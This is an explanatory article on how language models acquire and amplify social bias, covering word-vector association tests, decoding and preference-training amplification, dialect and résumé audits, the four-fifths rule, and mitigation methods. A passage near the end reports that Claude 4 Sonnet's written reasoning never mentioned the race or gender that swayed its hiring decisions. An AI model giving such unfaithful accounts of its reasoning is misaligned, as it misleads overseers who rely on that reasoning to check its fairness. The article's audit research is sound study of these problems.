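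In statistics, bias is an error that doesn't average out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it for a language model as

E[q] − p

where p is the probability of an output in the target data, q is the probability a trained model gives it, and E[q] is the average of q over many models trained separately. Suppose "he" follows "The engineer said that" 70% of the time in the text. If the models give "he" 75% on average, the statistical bias is 5 percentage points. If they give it 70%, the statistical bias is zero.

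A model is socially biased when it systematically describes or treats groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) adopts an older definition by Friedman and Nissenbaum, which covers computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". Deciding what is unfair requires a judgment that no formula supplies. A model that copies a prejudice exactly can have no statistical bias and still be socially biased. A developer who pushes the same model's output to 50/50 adds statistical bias, perhaps to remove social bias.

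Social bias can cause allocational or representational harm, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits to a 2017 paper by Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harm deprives people of a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Representational harm changes how people think about a group, as when an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) adds that allocational harms are immediate and easy to count, while representational ones build up over years. For example, a bank can compare its approval rates for two groups, but the effect on readers of a thousand stories about male engineers is hard to measure.

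A single skew can both repeat a stereotype and deprive people of recognition. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of the field, classifies a search engine that ranks male computer scientists above female ones as doing both.

### How text differs from the world

Training text is not a representative sample of people or events. Some people write far more of it than others. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that training data, where developers have released or described it, is often at least 90% English. What people write about is skewed too. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites counts in which about three quarters of film and television characters are men. In one set of films from several countries, women made up 15.7% of the doctors and 5.9% of the professors.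 *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* found that writers use even "person" and "people" more like words for men than like words for women, in a collection of over 630 billion English words.

Writers also leave out what everyone knows, which researchers call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this to efficiency, since writers gain little by repeating everyday knowledge that readers mostly share, and so mention the unusual instead. As a result, how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is. For example, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that heads are mentioned more often than kidneys, although people have more kidneys than heads.

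Reporting bias can skew text in either direction. A writer may specify "male nurse" because a man in that job is unusual, so counting such labels would make nursing look more male than it is. The pronouns that follow "the nurse" probably overstate the share of women instead.

Colors are a convenient test because anyone can check them. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colors people see in objects, the colors mentioned with those objects in text, and the predictions of fairly small language models. The predictions were closer to the text than to what people see. On average they exaggerated the text's distortion, by about 5% for objects with one typical color and 6% for objects with several. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and found that increasing model size reduces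 some of this distortion, presumably because a large model can also draw on passages that don't mention the object and a color side by side.

Finally, developers filter the text they collect. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of the text people copy most. A filter that drops pages with sexual words would also drop health advice and some gay writers' accounts of their own lives, so a larger share of the remaining text about gay people would be written by others.

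### Associations in word vectors

Well before chatbots became common, researchers showed that programs pick up associations from text. They used word vectors. A word's vector is a list of about 300 numbers that a program computes from the words that appear around it, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to these vectors. The Implicit Association Test measures how much faster people sort words when the categories fit together in their minds, such as flowers with pleasant things. For a vector, closeness takes the place of speed. Each word w gets a score:

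s(w) = average similarity of w to list A − average similarity of w to list B

Here list A might hold pleasant words such as "freedom" and list B unpleasant ones such as "filth". The effect size is the average score of the flowers minus that of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It can't exceed 2. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's 2016 preprint of the study gives these effect sizes:

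| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

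Only the direction of the figures can be compared between the columns, because the figures for people depend on how much individuals vary and those for vectors depend on how much words vary. The 1.81 therefore doesn't mean that the vectors are more sexist than the people.

The word vectors were pretrained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and nobody had added any views on race or gender. The same calculation recovered harmless associations, prejudices and facts from them. The gender scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015.

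A correlation that high still leaves room for a constant error, because adding the same male lean to every job would not change the correlation. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) looked for such an error in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. In word vectors trained on Google News, jobs with equal numbers of men and women had almost no lean. In vectors trained on historical American text, such jobs were closer to words for men in every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The average lean shrank after the 1950s as more women took up these occupations. The historical text thus reflected the share of men and women in each job but added a male lean, and a model that learns from old text can copy both.

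The title of the 2016 preprint included the words "necessarily contain human biases", which became "contain human-like biases" in the published article. The weaker title suits the evidence better. The paper contains a good argument that a program can't learn how people use words without learning their associations, and that nothing in the numbers distinguishes prejudices from other associations. But a system can learn an association without acting on it.

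Unlike word vectors, a language model's predictions depend on context. Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then asked the same models to write films, podcasts and other media about someone performing them. They scored the answers from −2 (male) to +2 (female) and compared them with a survey of 695 people in four countries. The direct answers of the five general-purpose models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. Across all eight models, the scores for the media were 0.72 points further toward male than the scores for the direct answers.

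One would expect this of a text predictor, since survey answers and film scripts are different kinds of text. The male share in the media the models generated was also close to the three quarters found in real films. This is only circumstantial evidence, because the researchers did not examine the training text. When the prompts were in English, the shift for the countries other than the United States was also much smaller and not statistically significant.

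### From 70 percent to 100

As the earlier 80/20 example showed, a low temperature can strengthen a skew that the model has copied exactly. If the text continues "The engineer said that" with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%, counting only these two words, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

The split is now about 84/16. Always choosing the most likely token makes it 100/0, so none of the engineers in the output are women, even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

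As with right-or-wrong rewards, always giving the more common answer is right most often. Here it is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing "he" and "she" in the text's proportions. Any system built to be right as often as possible will therefore tend to exaggerate the majority, even though the reason for picking the likeliest token usually has nothing to do with gender.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this effect in programs that label photographs. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but 16% in one program's labels for new photographs. Across 212 activities, the lean toward the more common gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by about 7 points for activities that already leaned at least 70% one way, though only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The program chose the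 combination of labels with the highest total score, so when a photograph gave little evidence of the person's gender, the activity could determine the gender label.

### Rewards for the typical answer

Preference training can sharpen the same split inside the model. A common version maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. For two possible answers, the best solution is simple:

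new odds = old odds × e^(reward advantage / β)

Suppose that judges very slightly prefer the typical "he", by 0.1, and that β is also 0.1. The exponent is the ratio of these two numbers, 1, so the odds rise from 7/3 (2.33) to 6.34, a split of about 86/14. With the same preference, a β of 0.05 gives 95/5 and a β of 0.2 gives 79/21.

| How the model produces the pronoun | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
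| Sampling from the base model | 70% | 30% |
| Base model, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Base model, always the likeliest token | 100% | 0% |
| After preference training, sampling | 86% | 14% |
| After preference training, temperature 0.5 | 98% | 2% |

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor typical answers, using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. It modeled the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model. If raters didn't care how typical an answer was, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

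When several answers are equally useful, training on this reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is the same as lowering the temperature. In the engineer example, an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to an α of about 0.12 and a temperature of 0.46. The measured values of α can't be applied directly to pronouns, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token of whole answers. Part of the measured preference may also be for quality, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing is probably easier to predict.

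*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes another study that found narrowing. Imitation training preserved the variety of a model's answers, but preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model's answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models lose most of their variety during imitation training instead, and that some produce output that is more varied than it should be.

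A model can also retain the original spread of answers when its usual responses don't show it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models repeatedly answered California and Texas. When asked for several states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a model family with published training stages, by making it assume a person's gender from an occupation and education. After every stage of post-training, the model was more likely than the base model to assume the person was a woman. A preference for typical text alone would have the opposite effect and make fictional engineers more male. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten assistants typically made 65% to more than 80% of their characters female. The formula allows for a shift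 toward women because it applies to whatever the judges reward. An advantage of 0.1 for "she" would turn the 70/30 split into 46/54. Nobody has shown that such a reward is the cause here, and the example answers used in imitation training could have had the same effect.

### Bias passed on through model-written text

The output of one model often becomes training text for another. Developers collect some of it from web pages and generate some deliberately, by having a large "teacher" model write examples for a smaller "student". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a student can end up with an "amplified, caricatured version of the teacher's social biases", because generated text overrepresents what was already common.

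In the engineer example, the bias could compound from one model to the next. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous one's output and reproduces it exactly. At a temperature of 1, the split stays near 70/30, apart from random variation. At a temperature of 0.9, it reaches 81/19 after five rounds. If every model also goes through the same preference training, the share of "he" is 86% in the first model, 95% in the second and 98% in the third. If half of each new training set is fresh human text with the original 70/30 split, the share instead levels off at about 92%.

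In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran this loop with a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it further on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, and in the other it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples.

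After each round, the model read real biographies and had to pick the right profession for each from two options. The researchers compared how often it was right for men and for women in the same profession, then combined the differences into a gap score, where zero means no difference. They also tracked the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

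| Round | Continued biographies: gap | MMLU | Whole biographies: gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The changes followed existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, especially for the continued biographies, where the gap widened while the MMLU score hardly changed.

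In the later rounds with whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting point while the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, perhaps because it was losing useful and stereotyped associations alike. On another test, CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred rose and fell without a clear trend. The researchers also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text. This is weak evidence that the model had not deteriorated, because that text was increasingly its own output, which is easy to predict.

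When the researchers discarded the trained model after each round and started again from an earlier one, using only the newly written biographies, the gap still rose to 17.9 or 18.9 and MMLU scores stayed at 37% or above, so accumulated damage to one model doesn't explain the whole effect. The experiment tested only one small model, one kind of text and one social bias. Developers of large models also mix in human text and filter model-written text, either of which could weaken the effect.

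### Is a model biased if it matches the employment figures?

Suppose that 70% of the engineers in some country are men, and that 70% of the engineers in a model's stories about that country are also men. One view is that this model is accurate and that any other ratio would mislead readers. The model would still fail one measure described in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), which counts a model as free of bias only if it mentions the groups equally often. Insisting on equality everywhere causes errors, such as the racially diverse Nazis produced by Google's Gemini and an answer in which Claude gave the same military fitness requirements for men and women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) mention both in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring differences between groups as the ideal.

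The opposing view is that employment figures partly record who was kept out of the profession. A model that repeats those figures in millions of stories and career tips may help preserve them. It's also unclear whose figures should count. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, people in the United States saw secretaries as mostly women and people in India saw them as mostly men.

Some of this disagreement disappears once the task is clear. Wang, Phan and colleagues separate descriptive questions from normative ones. "Which groups were overrepresented in this occupation in 2020?" is descriptive, and "all equally" can be a wrong answer. "Should employers try harder to recruit one of those groups?" is normative, and a test has to state the values used to mark the answer. A prompt such as "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the continuation should show the world as it is or as it should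 be. More than half of the 37 tests leave this open.

Judging a person is different from describing a population. In a group of 700 male and 300 female engineers, where 90% of the men and 90% of the women are good at their work, a model would be right to state that 30% of the engineers are women. But a particular woman in the group would have a 90% chance of being good at her work, the same as a man. An employer who counted the 30% against her would be confusing the share of engineers who are women with the share of women engineers who are good at their work.

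Bias is harder to judge when group figures do carry information about the individual. Suppose a set of biographies fit a surgeon and a nurse equally well, half come from each profession, and 70% of the surgeons are men and 70% of the nurses are women. Guessing "surgeon" for every man and "nurse" for every woman is right 70% of the time, against 50% for tossing a coin, but it gets every female surgeon wrong and no male surgeon wrong. Someone who cares only about the number of errors will accept this. The objection is that the errors fall on the same people each time, for a reason unrelated to their own record.

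US federal law generally supports the objection because it prohibits discrimination based on characteristics such as race and sex, but it has exceptions. In one test question by Wang, Phan and colleagues, for example, a synagogue is allowed to limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

More evidence reduces the conflict. If the biography mentions ten years of performing heart operations, gender adds almost nothing to the prediction, and a model that still gives it weight is clearly wrong. A story about an unnamed engineer offers no such evidence, so the developer has to choose a standard, such as local employment figures or equal numbers of men and women. The same set of stories can pass one standard and fail another.

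## Bias measured in current models, and attempts to reduce it

Bias is easier to judge in decisions about individuals than in stories about engineers. A researcher can give a model two job applications with the same qualifications and different names, and almost everyone will agree that the answers should match. Experiments like this have found biases in finished assistants, but not always in the same direction. Some models favor men or white applicants, while many newer ones slightly favor women or Black applicants, which is hard to explain if models only copy their training text.

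### Judgments of speakers by dialect

The best-known experiment, reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

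Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to African American English most closely matched the stereotypes Americans reported in a 1933 study, which were the most negative on record. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard English. No court decides a case on a tweet, so these figures are weak evidence about real trials, but they show that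 dialect alone can change a model's decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors added, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models rated the standard versions more favorably, even when they saw one tweet at a time. The average difference between the two versions, divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was, but below 0.2 for determination. On this measure, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. When the two versions appeared side by side, most of the gaps grew, by an average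 of 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

The largest gaps were for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which partly describe the writing itself. The retest is therefore better evidence that models treat the dialect as inferior than that they associate its speakers with laziness.

Models also continue African American English poorly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six newer models gave standard English continuations a higher probability even after a passage in the dialect. A good text predictor should match the passage, so this is a prediction failure, probably because the training text contains much less African American English than standard English.

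### Word associations in models that pass explicit tests

GPT-4 did well on older tests of social bias. On questions written to tempt a model into a stereotype when the text doesn't give the answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They then tried a less direct test, based on the Implicit Association Test that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted to word vectors. The model gets a list of words and writes one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. The score is

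bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + the same share for the second label − 1

A balanced answer scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven of 14 school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white", which scores 1.

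In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health and found bias on 19 of them.

A score of 1 may overstate the prejudice, because the test forces a choice for every word. A model that associates "agony" only slightly more with one label can still pick that label every time, just as greedy decoding always picks the more likely pronoun. English also uses "black" and "dark" for bad things that have nothing to do with people. The racial bias was strongest for those two words, weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

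A second test measured bias in the models' decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the white candidate for the executive job more often. Across the eight models, bias was weaker in decisions than in associations, and the models refused about 20% of the tasks. This test also forces the model to treat the candidates differently, because they can't both get the better job.

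*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of these associations weaken when a model reasons in writing. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own list when asked whether it could be wrong.

### Age and gender in generated résumés

Researchers can check stereotypes about age against official statistics. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appear younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. On the film website IMDb, where the ages are known, the women pictured were 6.5 years younger than the men on average. The text models in the study followed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a base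 model, jobs and social roles that were more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87.

ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. According to Nature Asia (2025), it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them less experience. When it rated résumés, it gave the highest marks to older men.

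The models match online media better than they match the census, which is good evidence that they copy a distortion in their sources. A gap of 1.6 years is small and would be hard to notice in any one résumé. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticize companies for relying on simple filters. A filter that looks for insults would not catch a résumé with a slightly later graduation date.

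### Résumé audits with conflicting results

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them matching applications under different names. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan received callbacks for about 9.7% of applications with typically white names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of test with 14 models and 6,006 real entry-level job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and took the names from the earlier experiments. The model saw one applicant at a time, at a temperature of 0, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A further set of pairs compared men with women. Here are some of the differences in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

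| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear difference | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favored men or white names. The 13 newer models either showed no clear difference or favored women and Black names. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names, at 3.01 points.

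Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five older models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model estimate a salary both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The men's average was 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the women's in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

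However, the men's and women's versions also used different descriptions. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore swapped these descriptions in 300 of the résumés. When the descriptions were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which some employers would consider relevant to pay.

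Other audits found no significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies that disagreed about the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but it found discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

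### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed the bias. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the preference for white applicants in its training text, later training pushed models too far the other way, and the newest models are closer to neutral. The results for OpenAI's models fit this sequence, but the audit includes only one model from 2023. That model had also gone through post-training, and newer models differ from it in training text and size as well. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version would be a better test.

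The choice of names may also affect the results. Names from the famous 2004 experiment, such as Lakisha and Jamal, appear in many articles about unfair hiring. A newer model may have learned to associate these names with that topic, and so favor them without favoring Black applicants in general.

Either way, a model that copied the hiring decisions described in its training text should favor white applicants, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. The reversal is therefore evidence against simple copying, at least for this kind of question. But the old associations persist. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini both favored Black names in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but rated tweets in African American English less favorably in the tests by Kondapally and colleagues. Post-training may have changed how models respond to obvious signs of race more than how they respond to dialect.

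Bias also depends on what the model is asked. A model can favor women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. This would be unsurprising in a text predictor, because people writing about hiring often say that employers shouldn't discriminate, while people writing about salaries often say that women earn less. Nobody has shown that this explains the results of Keita and colleagues, but it would explain why men had an advantage in one audit and women in another.

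Measured bias can depend more on the rest of the prompt than on the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no racial bias in three leading models with a simple hiring prompt. When the prompt also described the employer, the models favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points.

Results also vary with the job and the quality of the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies without names. One DeepSeek model rated a human resources résumé higher with women's names than with no name, but not with men's names. One version of ChatGPT gave higher ratings only to Black names, and only on an underqualified résumé. Since Gao and colleagues used only entry-level jobs, their results may not hold for senior ones.

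Finally, some of the disagreement comes from the test format. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the choice between asking for ratings and asking for a ranking made about as much difference as the applicants' race or gender. *Fragile preferences* found that when models compare résumés directly, the order of the résumés usually matters more than gender.

### How to read an audit

In a name audit, the most informative pairs are those in which the two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, with the white name getting the "yes" in 953 and the Black name in 443. If race made no difference, we would expect about 698 each way, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. With only 100 pairs, the same model would give different answers in about six, perhaps split four to two, which is too few to distinguish bias from chance.

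A model can show a small gap between groups even when many of its decisions change with the name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, although the gap was only 3 points. That works out to the Black name doing better in about 2,180 pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Many of these reversals may have little to do with race. According to *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. A careful audit therefore also compares names from the same group, or repeats the same prompt, to measure how much the answers vary for reasons other than race.

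Making more comparisons also produces more false positives. If a researcher makes 36 comparisons and treats a result as significant when it had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, about two will look significant even if the model is fair.

### The four-fifths rule

The US four-fifths rule reduces a set of decisions to one ratio. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for employers. Divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and treat a result below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If a program selects 30 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men, the ratio is

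0.30 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71

which is below 0.8. The program would have had to select 34 women to pass.

The rule does not account for chance. With 100 people in each group, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the program favored neither group. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

A real bias can also pass the test. If GPT-3.5-turbo had approved 50% of the white applicants, a gap of 2.12 points would give a ratio of 0.96, which passes. If it had approved 10%, the same gap would give 0.79, which fails. The result also depends on whether we count selections or rejections. In the first example, the program rejects 58% of the men and 70% of the women, a ratio of 0.83, which passes.

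Bias against a combination of groups can also go undetected when sex and race are measured separately. Suppose a program selects 50% of white women and Black men but only 30% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The ratios for sex and race are therefore both 1.0, although Black women are selected at only 0.6 times the rate of white women.

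The rule also doesn't account for qualifications, which differ between groups of real applicants. An audit with matched résumés avoids this problem, but it measures how a model treats invented applicants, not whom an employer hires. The rule covers only selection, so it wouldn't detect the salary gap that Keita and colleagues found.

### Balancing the training data

The most direct way to reduce bias is to change the training text. If "he" follows "The engineer said that" 80% of the time, a developer can add a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, which makes the split 50/50. This is easy for pronouns, but it also produces false sentences about real people. A model that learned only from balanced text would be worse at answering questions about how many engineers are women.

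Dialect is harder to balance, because someone has to rewrite each sentence. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the translated tweets to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard version. The gap between dialects shrank for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but when it compared two tweets, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

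The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. The training didn't remove the bias, and the ratings alone don't show how the training affected accuracy on other tasks.

### Preference training

Preference training improves what models say about groups when asked directly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, and scored the adjectives they associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

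| How the test indicated race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The second change is too small to distinguish from no change. The two models also differed in other ways, so feedback may not have caused all of the first change.

A larger comparison also suggests that post-training removes some bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that favored the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

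But preference training can make other biases worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that it strengthened stereotypes in word association tests. They attribute this to models becoming less likely to detect race. If a model doesn't detect that a question involves race, it can't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

Preference training removes much of the open bias but leaves a less visible kind. In hiring, it may instead replace the open bias with its opposite. The accuracy lost by reducing bias is hard to measure separately, because the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions and affects many other abilities.

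### Instructions to be fair

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy, and it works in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles. With a short hiring prompt, the difference in interview rates between Black and white applicants was close to zero.

The researchers then kept the instructions but made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favored Black applicants and women. The bias remained after the researchers deleted Meta's phrases about diversity, so those phrases weren't the cause.

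Asking the leading models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the instructions were working.

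Other attempts have been just as unpredictable. Kondapally and colleagues found that a fairness instruction sometimes worked better than their training method, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. Keita and colleagues told models to act as an expert with formal training in fairness, which widened the salary gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

### Removing an internal direction

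Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Their method changes the model's internal activity while it reads a résumé:

1. Run the model on invented descriptions of people that differ in race or gender, and average its activity for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
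4. Move the activity v to the midpoint at every token and in every layer:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activity lies along the direction. Suppose the average is 5 for descriptions of men and 1 for descriptions of women. The midpoint is 3, so the edit sets the value to 3 for every description and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

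With the edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic prompts. The share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points in the simple tests. The researchers also measured the cost in general knowledge, using MMLU:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
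| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss in performance is negligible for the first two models but not for the last. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model picks the best applicants, which is what an employer would want to know.

Karvonen and Marks found some evidence that this method removes the bias instead of hiding it. They took the names off the résumés, the usual way to make applications anonymous, and added membership in an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Morehouse or from a mostly white university such as Emory. Even without names, the models favored applicants from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the researchers had found the direction using other signs of race.

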